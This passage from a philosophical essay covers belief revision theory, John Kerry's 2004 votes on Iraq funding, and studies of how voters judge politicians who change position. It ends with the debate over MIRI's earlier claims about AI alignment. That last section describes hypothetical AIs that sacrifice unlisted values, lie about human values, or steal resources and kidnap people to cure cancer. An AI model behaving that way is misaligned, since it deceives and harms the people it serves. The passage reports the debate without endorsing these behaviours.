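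Correcting one claim often means giving up others. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (who also introduced the preface paradox) published a theory of how a rational person makes such changes, now called the AGM theory after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had previously worked on how legal codes change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains the theory and its later developments.

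The theory represents a person's beliefs by a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. Nobody thinks of all those consequences, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested that K contains what a person is committed to believing, not what she actually believes. K can change in three ways:

| Operation | What happens to K | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | The person adds p and whatever follows, and removes nothing | K + p |
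| Contraction | She removes p, and enough else that p no longer follows | K ÷ p |
| Revision | She adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it | K ∗ p |

To revise by p, she first contracts by not-p and then expands by p. This rule, called the Levi identity, is written K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p. She contracts first because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. If she added p while she still believed not-p, K would contain every sentence in the language and would no longer show which ones she had believed before.

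Suppose the historian's biography is about a sea captain, and that it includes these claims:

- The captain wrote the diary in the town museum.
- If he wrote the diary, he was in Lisbon in May 1803, because its writer describes a month there.
- He was in Lisbon in May 1803.

A reader sends her records showing that the captain spent all of that May in a London hospital, and she accepts them. Before she can add that he was not in Lisbon, she has to remove the claim that he was. Removing that claim alone isn't enough, because it follows from the other two. She therefore looks for the largest parts of her list from which it doesn't follow. There are two, each a single claim. She can keep the claim that he wrote the diary and conclude that he invented or misdated the stay in Lisbon. Or she can keep the link between the diary and Lisbon and conclude that somebody else wrote the diary. Under the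 theory, if she has no preference, she should keep only what the two options share. They share nothing here, so she drops both claims.

Gärdenfors proposed that people choose which belief to give up by how entrenched each one is, that is, how reluctant they should be to lose it. A belief is more entrenched if it explains more or is more useful in further inquiry. A scientist faced with a surprising measurement should normally give up a belief about a single fact before a law of nature. If the captain's authorship of the diary explains its handwriting and the family secrets in it, the historian should keep that claim and stop trusting what he wrote about Lisbon. If one belief entails another, she can't consistently rank the first as more entrenched, because giving up the second means giving up the first too.

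The theory doesn't supply the ranking, so two people with the same beliefs can respond differently to the same news. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds his belief about Smith independently, while Bob holds his only because he thinks she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. A critic could not tell from their earlier statements alone which of them had changed his mind correctly.

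The original theory also assumes that a person always accepts new information, but an author need not believe every letter she receives. In 1997, Makinson proposed a version in which some core beliefs are immune to revision and a person rejects any information that conflicts with them.

The theory Makinson helped create can't represent the author in his earlier paradox. Her 301 beliefs are inconsistent, so the set of everything that follows from them contains every sentence, however absurd. Later theorists avoided this by using a belief base, which lists only the beliefs a person holds independently, leaving out those that merely follow from them. Two inconsistent bases can differ, so a base can represent the historian's beliefs without including every sentence.

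### Removing a belief and putting it back

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson wanted contraction to remove as little as possible. One of their conditions for this, the recovery postulate, has caused more debate than any other. It requires that a person who removes a belief and then adds it back regains everything she lost. This is often reasonable. Someone who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then finds it there, returns to the beliefs she had before.

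In one counterexample to recovery, a reader comes to believe from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend tells him that the book is a historical novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. Later he learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. He should now believe only that, but recovery requires him to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although his only evidence for this was the novel.

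This happens because K includes all the logical consequences of his beliefs. When he believed that Cleopatra had a son, he was also committed to the sentence "If she had a child, she had a son." That sentence doesn't help prove that she had a child, so he keeps it when he removes the belief that she did. Once he adds that belief back, it follows that she had a son.

The results can be worse when the new belief differs from the old one. Suppose someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and therefore a criminal. She learns something that makes her give up the belief that he is a criminal, so she gives up both beliefs. Then she hears that he is a shoplifter. This implies that he is a criminal, so by recovery she must again believe that he is a mass murderer.

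Belief bases avoid the problem. If the reader's base lists only the son and the daughter, he removes both when he stops believing that Cleopatra had children, and gets neither back when he learns that she had a child. Theorists have also tried to drop recovery while keeping sets that include every consequence of the beliefs in them, but the most plausible attempt links unrelated beliefs in a strange way. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but on this proposal there is always one that she can't give up without losing the other. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has found a satisfactory alternative.

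### Answering to one's earlier and later selves

The AGM theory shows how to respond to new information. It says little about whether a person should also try to agree with herself over time. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this kind, which he called Reflection. Someone who is sure that tomorrow she will be 80% confident of rain should be 80% confident of it now. More generally, her probability for A, supposing that at a later time t her probability for A will be x, should be x:

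P(A | Pₜ(A) = x) = x

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen defended a broader version, on which a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may hold at a given later time. He imagined a weather forecaster who announces at 6 p.m. that there is a 50% chance of rain and updates the forecast overnight. If his procedures guarantee that the morning forecast will be below 20% whatever data arrive, something is wrong with his evening forecast.

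The historian can expect to change her mind without violating Reflection. Suppose that over the next year she will check every claim by a method that never fails. She expects to reject about three of them. For any particular claim, she thinks there is a 99% chance that she will become certain of it and a 1% chance that she will reject it. Her expected future confidence in it is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0, or 99%, which is her confidence now. If she knew that she would reject the claim about Lisbon, Reflection would require her to reject it today.

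Van Fraassen first supported Reflection with an argument about betting. In a simpler version, a boy called Pierino values one block as much as three marbles, but knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He is willing to trade three marbles for one block now, and to trade nine blocks for three marbles in a year. He ends up with the same number of marbles and eight fewer blocks, and he could have foreseen this. By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on such arguments, because they depend on a possibly oversimplified theory of decisions. He appealed instead to integrity, arguing that a person who forms opinions seriously must be able to stand behind the way she will revise them, and that she can't if she violates Reflection.

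Ulysses is an obvious counterexample. He believed steering towards the sirens would be disastrous, but expected to believe the opposite once he heard them sing. Hedden gives two everyday cases. Someone who plans to go out drinking may expect to think later that she can drive home safely, but she shouldn't believe it now. And someone eating cereal shouldn't be unsure now what she is eating just because she will have forgotten in ten years.

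Van Fraassen replied that a person who has forgotten a particular breakfast should have no definite opinion about it, and that a completely vague opinion doesn't conflict with being certain now. He also said that if drink or a siren's song stops someone from forming considered opinions, what she says in that state doesn't express her opinion. This is convincing for a man who repeats what a torturer dictates, but less so for a diner halfway through a bottle of wine, who still has opinions. Van Fraassen admitted that such cases are hard to classify.

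Hedden rejects Reflection and every other basic rule that requires a person to agree with herself over time. In his view, what she should believe now depends only on her present state of mind, including her evidence. Her beliefs about her own past or future opinions should count in the same way as her beliefs about other people's. He compares a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at each meal, with a conference of physicists who disagree about which interpretation is right. Frank seems irrational and the others don't. Hedden attributes this to the others having different evidence while Frank's stays the same, rather than to Frank being one person and the others being many.

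In one of his arguments, Hedden considers an imaginary machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the woman, but we can work out what the copies should believe about physics from their evidence alone. Hedden concludes that rules of rational belief shouldn't depend on who is the same person as whom.

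Hedden also rejects the betting argument. Two people can each act reasonably and still produce a worse result for both, as when two prisoners each confess although both would be better off if neither did. He thinks that a person's earlier and later selves can be in the same position. Anyone who insists that one of them must be irrational is already assuming that people have to agree with themselves over time, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

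To criticise Frank, however, Hedden needs the claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational state of opinion. Many philosophers reject this claim, since jurors who hear the same case often disagree and all seem reasonable. Hedden answers that jurors bring different background knowledge to a trial, and that someone can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable in the ordinary sense. If he is wrong and the evidence sometimes permits several opinions, Frank may be able to switch between them repeatedly without breaking any of Hedden's rules. Hedden suggests that a rule against being disposed to switch could prevent this, but he admits that it might still allow some dramatic changes.

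A different objection is that thinking takes time. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some rules of rationality govern processes, and that Hedden's arguments don't count against those rules. *Reasons without Persons*, a review of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a student who wants a degree and has to choose a subject and keep to it for years. The example is more persuasive for plans than for beliefs, since she would never graduate if she dropped her plan every morning, but revising her views on physics that often wouldn't prevent them from being right.

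Suppose the historian said last year that the captain was in Lisbon, and now says that he was in London. Van Fraassen's rule doesn't forbid the change, since last year she could not foresee that the hospital records would turn up. She would have been at fault only if she had known then that she would later reject the claim and had still believed it. The rule may also require someone who often changes her mind about a subject to be less confident now. Van Fraassen considered his own case, in which he was 98% sure after reading an article that croissants are healthy, but knew that he often changed his mind about such things. He thought his later opinion would probably be too vague to conflict with his present one.

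Hedden would judge the historian's two opinions as if two historians had held them. Each opinion fits the evidence she had at the time, so neither is irrational. If she had changed her mind without new evidence, at least one opinion would have been less than ideally rational. But it might have been the earlier one, in which case the change would have been an improvement.

On Hedden's view, an author should defer to her past self, as to anyone else, only if that self had all her present evidence and more, and assessed it rationally. If Ray Bradbury knew in 2007 that he had remembered his reasons for writing *Fahrenheit 451* better when he spoke on the radio in 1956, and had learned nothing relevant since, he should have trusted what he said then.

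## John Kerry's two votes and how the public judges a change of position

A politician who changes his mind has usually told many people what he thought before, and they can hold him to it whatever he now believes. On 16 March 2004 John Kerry, a senator from Massachusetts who was running for president against George W. Bush, told an audience in West Virginia, "I actually did vote for the $87 billion before I voted against it." Bush mocked him for the sentence during the campaign, and it is still a standard example of a politician contradicting himself.

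### The two votes

In 2003 Bush asked Congress for $87 billion for military operations and reconstruction in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kerry and Joe Biden, then also a senator, proposed an amendment to help pay for this by suspending part of Bush's tax cuts. According to FactCheck.org's *Did Kerry Vote “No” on Body Armor for Troops?*, the change would have applied to people earning at least $400,000 a year. The Office of Senator Kerry (2003) described them as the wealthiest 1% of Americans.

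On 2 October the Senate voted 57 to 42 to table the amendment, which killed it without a vote on the amendment itself. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 373* lists both Massachusetts senators among the 42 who voted no. On 17 October the Senate passed the whole package, without the tax change. Kerry voted against it, and The New American gives the tally as 87 to 12.

His vote "for the $87 billion" was therefore, strictly, a vote against killing an amendment. Even if the amendment had passed, senators would still have had to vote on the package. So the first half of his remark is true only in the loose sense that voting to keep a plan under consideration counts as voting for it.

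Kerry's two votes don't conflict. He supported spending the money if a tax on the rich paid for it, and opposed spending it without the tax. Similarly, a tenant can vote for a new roof if the landlord pays and against it if the tenants pay.

### How people heard the remark

Kerry was defending himself against a television advertisement that Bush's campaign launched in West Virginia the same day. Its narrator said Kerry had "voted against funding our soldiers", then listed body armour, higher combat pay and better health care for reservists. After each item, a Senate clerk called Kerry's name and a voice answered "No." The Senate actually held only one vote, on the entire package. The body armour cost $300 million, about a third of 1% of the total, and the Pentagon needed it because as many as 40,000 soldiers had gone to Iraq without the best kind.

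The Los Angeles Times' *Battlefront Shifts to West Virginia* reports that Kerry also explained that he had supported a version of the bill that rolled back tax cuts for the wealthiest. Two days later the campaign updated the advertisement with footage of him saying the famous sentence, but left out the explanation.

Without the explanation, the sentence is misleading, mainly because "it" would normally refer to the same thing as "the $87 billion". Both plans included that sum, so a listener can't tell that there were two plans without already knowing. Even specialists have missed the difference. Fritz writes in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* that Kerry "voted for a military appropriations bill only to vote against it later".

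Even if Kerry had voted both ways on one bill, his sentence would not contradict itself, because it reports two events on different days. Bush's campaign took it as evidence of equivocation, meaning that nobody could tell what Kerry stood for. Whether that is fair depends on what each vote and statement committed him to, and whether he later withdrew any of those commitments.

Kerry tried to explain the remark in a television interview that September. According to CBS News' *Kerry Admits Clumsy Words On Iraq*, he called it "one of those inarticulate moments" but said that it reflected his real position and that he had cast the final vote as a protest. He also said he had made the remark late in the evening during the primaries, when he was tired. The Washington Examiner's *When Was He For It (Before He Was Against It)?* (2004) pointed out that he had spoken at about noon, two weeks after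 the primary contest ended. That makes his excuse for the wording doubtful but doesn't affect his account of the votes.

### Commitment stores and retraction

Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, offered a simple model of public commitment in *Fallacies* (1970). Each person in a debate has a commitment store, which is a list of statements that the others can hold him to. The list changes according to rules, which in one of Hamblin's versions are roughly these:

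1. When a speaker asserts a statement, it enters his store. It also enters the listener's store unless she immediately denies it, questions it or says that she isn't committed to it.
2. When someone says "no commitment" about a statement, it leaves his store.
3. When someone asks "why?" about a statement, the other person must give reasons for it, deny it or withdraw it.
4. When a person's store contains both a statement and its negation, the other person may demand that he resolve the conflict. He must then withdraw one of them.

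Under the fourth rule, a proper accusation of self-contradiction points to two statements in the speaker's store, and the speaker can answer by giving one up. Bush's campaign could not have made this accusation about Kerry's sentence, because "I voted for it" and "I later voted against it" are not negations of each other. It would have needed to find both "The Senate should provide the $87 billion" and "The Senate should not provide the $87 billion" in his store. Kerry could have answered that the second was only ever in his store with a condition about who would pay.

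Hamblin's first rule suits a debate between two people better than an election. If it applied to television advertisements, a candidate who ignored one would be committed to everything in it. Still, candidates sometimes worry that voters will take silence as an admission, which may be why Kerry answered this advertisement so quickly.

The second rule makes retraction very easy. In 1973, during the Watergate scandal, President Nixon's press secretary, Ron Ziegler, announced, "This is the operative statement. The others are inoperative." The Psychonomic Society quotes this as a monumental example of a political reversal. Under Hamblin's rule, Ziegler successfully retracted the earlier statements. But a retraction doesn't excuse a speaker for having said something untrue, so reporters could still ask why the White House had made those statements and whether it had known they were false.

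Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe looked for stricter rules in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). Nobody could win an argument against people who could always withdraw what they had said, but people who could never withdraw anything would be afraid to concede a point and unable to correct their mistakes. Walton and Krabbe concluded that the right rules depend on the kind of conversation. In what they called a rigorous persuasion dialogue, a person may not take back a concession, so his opponent can safely build an argument on it. In a permissive one he may take it back, but if it obviously follows from other statements he still accepts, his opponent can make him choose between restoring it and dropping one of those.

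This resembles the contraction of private beliefs in the AGM theory, except that here another person enforces it. Walton and Krabbe also allowed for commitments that a speaker has never stated and may not know he has, such as an assumption behind his argument. These are harder to withdraw because someone first has to identify them.

Kerry had one commitment of this kind that was more awkward for him than his famous sentence. National Review quotes a television interview of 14 September 2003, in which a journalist asked whether he would vote against the $87 billion if his amendment failed. Kerry replied that he didn't think any senator would "abandon our troops", and called it irresponsible to cut and run. He didn't say how he would vote, but viewers could reasonably infer that he would support the money. If they may hold him to what he implied, his reasoning seems to have been:

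- Abandoning the troops would be irresponsible.
- Voting against the money would abandon the troops.
- He would therefore not vote against the money.

A month later he voted against it. He could not withdraw only the conclusion, because it follows from the two premises for anyone who means to act responsibly. He was unlikely to give up the first premise, so he had to give up the second, which he had never stated. He in effect gave it up when he later called his vote a protest. The 87 to 12 tally supports this defense, since the package did not depend on his vote, but his protest was harmless only because most of his colleagues did not join it.

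National Review argued that the interview ruled out Kerry's defence of his vote. The interview does make it hard for him to claim that he had always intended to oppose the money without the tax change, but it doesn't affect his claim that the two votes in October were about different plans. He also explained his opposition in a speech. *Summer Soldiering*, a hostile editorial in The New York Sun, quotes him saying "I cannot vote" for the package and complaining that too few other countries were sharing the burden.

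### Keeping score

The American philosopher Robert Brandom described commitment in more detail in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He took from David Lewis, another American philosopher, a comparison between conversation and baseball, in which the score determines what players may do next. In Brandom's version, each person in a conversation keeps a score of everyone's commitments and entitlements. A speaker is entitled to a claim if she has a right to make it, usually because she could justify it. A voter who kept Kerry's score would proceed roughly as follows:

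1. When Kerry makes a claim, she adds it to his commitments.
2. She also adds whatever she thinks follows from it.
3. She treats him as entitled to the claim unless she has a reason to challenge it.
4. She checks whether it is incompatible with his other commitments. Two claims are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. If she finds such a pair, she stops treating him as entitled to either until he resolves the conflict.
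5. If he withdraws a claim, she removes it, along with anything she had added only because of it.

Hamblin's rule requires a statement and its exact negation, but the fourth step also covers contraries, such as "The shop is open" and "The shop is closed".

Brandom also used incompatibility to explain entailment. One claim entails another if everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. The advertisement invited viewers to infer "Kerry opposed body armour" from "Kerry voted against the package". This inference fails the test because "Kerry wanted every soldier to have body armour" is incompatible with the claim that he opposed it but compatible with the claim that he voted against the package. He could have wanted the armour and objected to how Bush was paying for the package.

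In the second step, scorekeepers rely on their own beliefs, so two voters watching the same candidate can reach different scores. The table compares a sympathetic voter with a hostile one, with each of Kerry's votes treated as a public statement of support or opposition.

| Date | What Kerry did or said | Sympathetic score | Hostile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2003 | Said that no senator would abandon the troops | The troops must have support | He will vote for the money in any case |
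| 2 October 2003 | Voted against killing the amendment | The Senate should spend the money and tax the rich to pay for it | The Senate should spend the money |
| 17 October 2003 | Voted against the package | The Senate should not spend the money on these terms | The Senate should not spend the money |
| 16 March 2004 | Said he had voted for it, then against it | He voted on two different plans | He voted both ways on one plan |
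| 29 September 2004 | Called the sentence inarticulate and the final vote a protest | He regrets the wording and keeps the position | He is making excuses |

The sympathetic voter finds no incompatible pair of commitments, while the hostile voter finds two, because the commitments of 17 October conflict with both earlier ones. But even she should ask whether Kerry had replaced the earlier commitments. A legislator's latest vote on a question normally counts as his position. If so, the two conflicts show that Kerry changed his mind within five weeks, perhaps for bad reasons, but not that he held incompatible commitments at the same time.

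One worry is that this theory makes self-contradiction depend on who is listening. Brandom can reply that scorekeepers make mistakes. A voter who thinks the Senate voted twice on the same plan is wrong about what happened, and the Senate's records can correct her. She would also be wrong to ignore a speaker's qualification. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kerry Says War Siphoning Billions From Home Front*, an interviewer asked Kerry in January 2004 whether he was one of the antiwar candidates. He answered "I am", but only in the sense that he thought Bush had gone to war in the wrong way. He had earlier said that he supported Bush's decision to disarm Saddam Hussein. "I am" alone would be hard to reconcile with that, but the qualification makes the two statements compatible, because a person can support a decision and still object to the way it was carried out.

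Real voters also forget the positions candidates have taken. Adam Putnam, Christopher Wahlheim and Larry Jacoby tested this with excerpts from two debates between fictitious candidates, who sometimes changed position between debates. The Psychonomic Society reports that participants in three studies were worse at remembering a candidate's latest position if he had changed it, largely because they gave his old position instead. Those who noticed the change remembered the new position about as well as one stated only in the second debate. When the researchers told participants to watch for changes, those who later recalled a change remembered the new position even better. So an opponent who draws attention to a reversal may help voters learn what the candidate now thinks.

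### What a change of position costs

Psychologists began testing how people judge changes of position in the 1970s. In the 1976 presidential campaign, Gerald Ford complained that his opponent, Jimmy Carter, "wanders, he wavers, he waffles and he wiggles". In 1979, Allgeier and colleagues had psychology students read a stranger's answers to two surveys. If the answers had changed, the students thought the stranger less decisive, less reliable and a worse leader. The researchers called this the waffle phenomenon.

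In *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, Robison (2016) uses Kerry's remark as an example of a poor explanation and tests whether better ones help. In the first of two experiments, 1,550 American adults read about an unnamed candidate's position on the Dream Act, an immigration bill. He either kept his position or switched, and if he switched he gave no reason, appealed to fairness, or said he had weighed the bill's likely good and bad results. In the second, 1,078 people read about a member of Congress and a bill on patents. Some versions, used as a neutral baseline, didn't mention whether he had changed position. In others he had changed, and either gave no reason or cited new information or his conscience. In another, opponents accused him of switching but fact-checkers cleared him.

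Participants rated the politician's character and how warmly they felt towards him. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. A difference of 0.3 is fairly small.

| Bill | Comparison | What participants read | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Consistent candidate | Switched, no reason | −0.30 |
| Immigration | Consistent candidate | Switched, weighed the results | −0.26 |
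| Immigration | Consistent candidate | Switched, appealed to fairness | −0.15 |
| Patents | Neutral baseline | Accused of switching, but cleared | −0.28 |
| Patents | Neutral baseline | Switched, no reason | −0.40 |
| Patents | Neutral baseline | Switched, cited conscience | −0.15 |
| Patents | Neutral baseline | Switched, cited new information | −0.04 |

In the patent experiment, citing new information removed nearly all the penalty for switching, and citing conscience removed more than half. The evidence from the immigration experiment is weaker. Appealing to fairness halved the average penalty, but the true penalty could plausibly have been anywhere from zero to 0.34, which is more than the average penalty for switching without giving a reason.

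It isn't clear why good explanations helped. Robison expected them to work by persuading people that the new position was right or that the politician had good motives, but neither idea got much support. The appeal to fairness won some people over to the immigration bill when the candidate had moved to support it, but these were mainly liberals, who were already inclined to like it. Participants in that experiment who read a reason, if anything, attached more importance to the candidate's wish to win votes.

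The politician whom fact-checkers cleared lost about 0.28 although he hadn't changed his position, which suggests that even a false accusation can do damage. An experiment in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism* (Gooch, 2022) seems to point the other way. In it, 2,694 Americans read about a candidate for the House of Representatives who promised to raise the annual cap on asylum seekers from 15,000 to 50,000. Participants who read only about the promise gave him an average rating of 49.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 53.3 among those who read that he kept the promise in office, and 42.8 among those who read that he decided to leave the cap unchanged.

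Other participants also read that people were criticising him for flip-flopping. Gooch predicted that this criticism would lower his rating further, but it raised the rating instead. Criticism from voters brought it to 46.4, and criticism from the media added 3.8 points. Criticism from activists added 2.1 points, which could easily be due to chance. Gooch suggests that participants may have seen the critics as piling on.

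The two results are compatible. In Robison's experiment, participants first learned of any inconsistency from the accusation. In Gooch's, everyone in the comparison already knew that the candidate had broken his promise, so the criticism told them only that others were angry about it. Even after the criticism, he was less popular than if he had kept his word. The backfire is also uncertain, because Gooch made three such comparisons and the two that found it only just reached statistical significance.

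The size of the penalty in Gooch's experiment is also hard to interpret. The candidate always moved in the conservative direction, so participants could have rated him low either because he switched or because they wanted a higher cap. Switching did, however, raise the share of participants who could not say whether he was liberal or conservative by 7.2 percentage points, compared with keeping his promise.

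### Reversals after a crisis

Circumstances sometimes give a politician a good reason to change position. Angela Merkel's government extended the working lives of Germany's nuclear plants, but after the accident at Fukushima in March 2011 she began to push for closing them. A survey experiment in Germany in late 2022 tested whether voters judge a change of position less harshly when there is such a reason for it.

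The 3,127 participants read about an invented party's policies on nuclear power and on vaccinating children against Covid-19. In some versions the party reversed both policies, and experts said it did so to join a coalition, because it had a new leader, because of new scientific evidence, or because of a crisis. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to vote for it.

On vaccination, participants rated the party about half a point lower if it reversed its policy, whatever the reason. They even rated a party that kept its policy despite a crisis or new evidence about a quarter of a point higher than one that changed in response. On nuclear power, they forgave a reversal in response to a crisis, but not one in response to new evidence.

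These results are surprising because new information was the most effective excuse in Robison's experiment. But in that experiment the politician gave the reason himself, and participants never learned which side of the patent question he had ended up on, whereas most Germans in 2022 probably had opinions about vaccines and nuclear plants. Those opinions mattered more than the party's reasons. The German participants rated a party that moved to their side higher than a consistent one, even when it moved to get into government. People who trusted politicians were also much more tolerant of reversals.

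Kerry's audience would probably have differed in the same way. A voter who thought the rich should help pay for the war would have seen his second vote as a stand on principle. One who wanted the Senate to approve the money immediately had a reason to dislike that vote, whether or not it was consistent with the first.

### Moral positions and surprise

Kerry had described support for the troops as a matter of responsibility as well as money. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) tested whether people judge a change of position more harshly when the speaker had defended the original position on moral grounds. Fradera (2018), in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, describes one of their 15 studies. Nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on same-sex marriage or the death penalty and defended it as a matter of either justice or cost. They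 rated the politician before and after learning that he or she had changed sides.

Participants thought a politician who changed position was more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support if the first position had been moral. Even people who agreed with the new position saw hypocrisy, though slightly less. The politician gave a reason for the change, which in some versions appealed to the same value as before. For example, one leader had supported the death penalty as a matter of justice, and later opposed it because justice means never risking the execution of an innocent person.

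The other studies used different issues and included business leaders. Fritz reports that the moral leader seemed significantly more hypocritical in 11 of the 15 studies and less effective in 5. The moral leader also received significantly less support in 3 of the 5 studies that measured it. The combined results, from nearly 6,000 participants, supported the main finding, though the effect was modest.

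Both leaders in the main comparison changed their minds, so these results measure only the extra penalty for having first taken a moral position, not the full penalty for changing. On Walton and Krabbe's view, one could say that people treat moral commitments as harder to retract than practical ones. A person who calls something unjust seems to be promising not to trade that position away later.

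Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty (2023) proposed a simpler explanation, that people are more surprised when someone abandons a view he seemed certain of. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes their experiments. In the first, a man called Cody opposed the death penalty, either on moral grounds or because of its expense, and then voted for it. Participants thought his moral opposition would be harder to change, were more surprised when he abandoned it, and judged him more hypocritical.

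In a later example with no moral content, a man praised chocolate ice cream, either passionately or mildly, and served vanilla at his party. Participants thought he was more hypocritical when his praise was passionate. In another experiment, participants learned that people in an invented historical culture changed their moral beliefs all the time, and they judged a member of that culture less harshly for going against his own moral beliefs.

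These experiments show that certainty can produce the effect without morality, but morality could still add to it, since a moral position could be worse to abandon even when people are equally surprised. The theory also implies, oddly, that a politician who constantly changes his mind should seem less hypocritical, because his changes no longer surprise anyone. Teeny accepts that surprise can mislead people in this way, and warns that constituents shouldn't excuse a politician just because they have got used to him.

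### What the experiments leave out

Fritz argues that these studies don't show that the public will treat an honest change of mind as hypocrisy. A hypocrite, in this sense, only pretends to care about the values he professes. Someone who comes to believe that factory farming is wrong and stops eating meat is not pretending. To tell the two apart, people need evidence of what a person believes, and Fritz thinks the short stories in the experiments leave out the evidence they normally use.

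In real life voters can see a politician's face and hear her voice, and they may have known her for years. They can ask what she stood to gain, how quickly she changed position and how often she has done so before. Joe Biden gave them reason for doubt in 2019, when he was seeking the Democratic nomination and reversed his support for the Hyde Amendment, a ban on most federal funding for abortions. His campaign had reaffirmed that support earlier the same week.

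A few written lines are a poor substitute for a political career, but some of the missing details would make participants more suspicious. Fritz acknowledges this about information on what a leader stood to gain. The German experiment gave the party's motives, and participants mostly punished the party even when those motives were respectable. Seeing faces and hearing voices may not help much either. Fritz cites a review of experiments in which people could tell lies from truths only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. He replies that those experiments also removed the background knowledge people normally have.

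Two studies that included a little more of the story provide better support for Fritz. In the first, by Kreps and colleagues, a leader changed his or her moral position after a transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row. Participants still thought the leader hypocritical, but also more courageous. In the second, by Teeny and colleagues, a man who opposed the death penalty happened to attend an event where speakers gave moral arguments for it, and then voted for it. Participants who knew about the event judged him less hypocritical than those who didn't.

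By Fritz's tests, the evidence about Kerry is mixed. He voted against the package while he was competing for the Democratic nomination with Howard Dean, who had opposed the war, so he had something to gain. His rivals accused him of trying to please both sides. But he had stated his condition about taxes before either vote. Fritz advises politicians who change their minds to explain their reasons fully, because people tend to take detail as a sign of honesty. Kerry had given his reasons in the Senate and again in West Virginia, but viewers of the new advertisement heard only 13 of his words, which didn't include those reasons.

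## The dispute over what AI researchers at MIRI had earlier claimed

Since 2023, people have argued over what researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, used to say about the dangers of artificial intelligence. What the researchers once believed is harder to establish than Kerry's votes, which his critics could check in the Senate's records, because the evidence is spread across many essays, talks and forum comments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI in 2000, is best known for arguing that an AI much smarter than people would probably kill everyone. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Rob Bensinger, who works on its communications, largely agree with him.

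MIRI studied alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what people want. Its researchers often imagined an AI that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. If the rule omits something the programmers care about, such an AI will sacrifice it whenever that raises the score. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that usually followed instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. Some people thought this refuted MIRI's earlier claims, but MIRI's researchers replied that their critics had misread them.

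### What Barnett claimed

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about the future of AI, offered a more careful version of the criticism. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued roughly as follows:

1. MIRI's researchers used to think it would be hard to specify an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person does.
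2. They also thought it would be hard to get an AI to care about maximising that function.
3. People can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good or bad, and its answers come close to an average person's. It therefore goes a long way towards supplying the function.
4. MIRI's researchers should conclude that alignment is easier than they thought.

Barnett later added a note at the top: "I'm not saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values." He accepted that MIRI had always expected a smart AI to understand what people value. An explicit function goes further because people can use it, whereas an AI that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

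| Achievement | MIRI's old view, according to Barnett | MIRI's old view, according to Yudkowsky and Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| An AI understands human values | Not the obstacle | Not the obstacle |
| People have a usable function that judges outcomes about as well as an average person | Hard, and an important part of the problem | Not an important part of the problem |
| An AI pursues human values | Hard | Hard, and the main problem |

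The conflict arises because MIRI's researchers say they never held the view Barnett attributes to them. If he is right, they could say they have changed their minds, and nobody could accuse them of contradicting themselves.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right content into its preferences. He had stressed the complexity of human values because the more complex they are, the more has to go into the AI's preferences and the more can go wrong. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but can't be built for other reasons.

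Barnett complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. Much of Yudkowsky's comment did attack that claim, but his comparison with ball bearings answers Barnett. It implies that a function for judging outcomes is also on the easy side of the problem, no matter who can use it. Bensinger made the same point more directly after Barnett had clarified what he meant: "I don't think MIRI ever considered this an important part of the alignment problem."

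Bensinger also asked what anyone would gain from such a function, since an AI could already find out what people value by telephoning someone at random, and nobody thinks this solves any of the alignment problem. Another commenter objected that a person on the telephone would be too slow and know too little about the AI's plans to judge each of its decisions, whereas programmers could build a language model into the system. This is a good reason to think GPT-4 is more useful than a phone call, but it doesn't show what MIRI's researchers thought in 2016.

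### Texts that both sides quote

Barnett and Bensinger cite the same passage from a MIRI research agenda. It describes a superintelligent system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. The agenda warns that a system smart enough to work out its makers' intentions must still be built to pursue them. Bensinger's quotation ends there, but Barnett also quotes the next paragraph, which calls it "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks" to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine can read.

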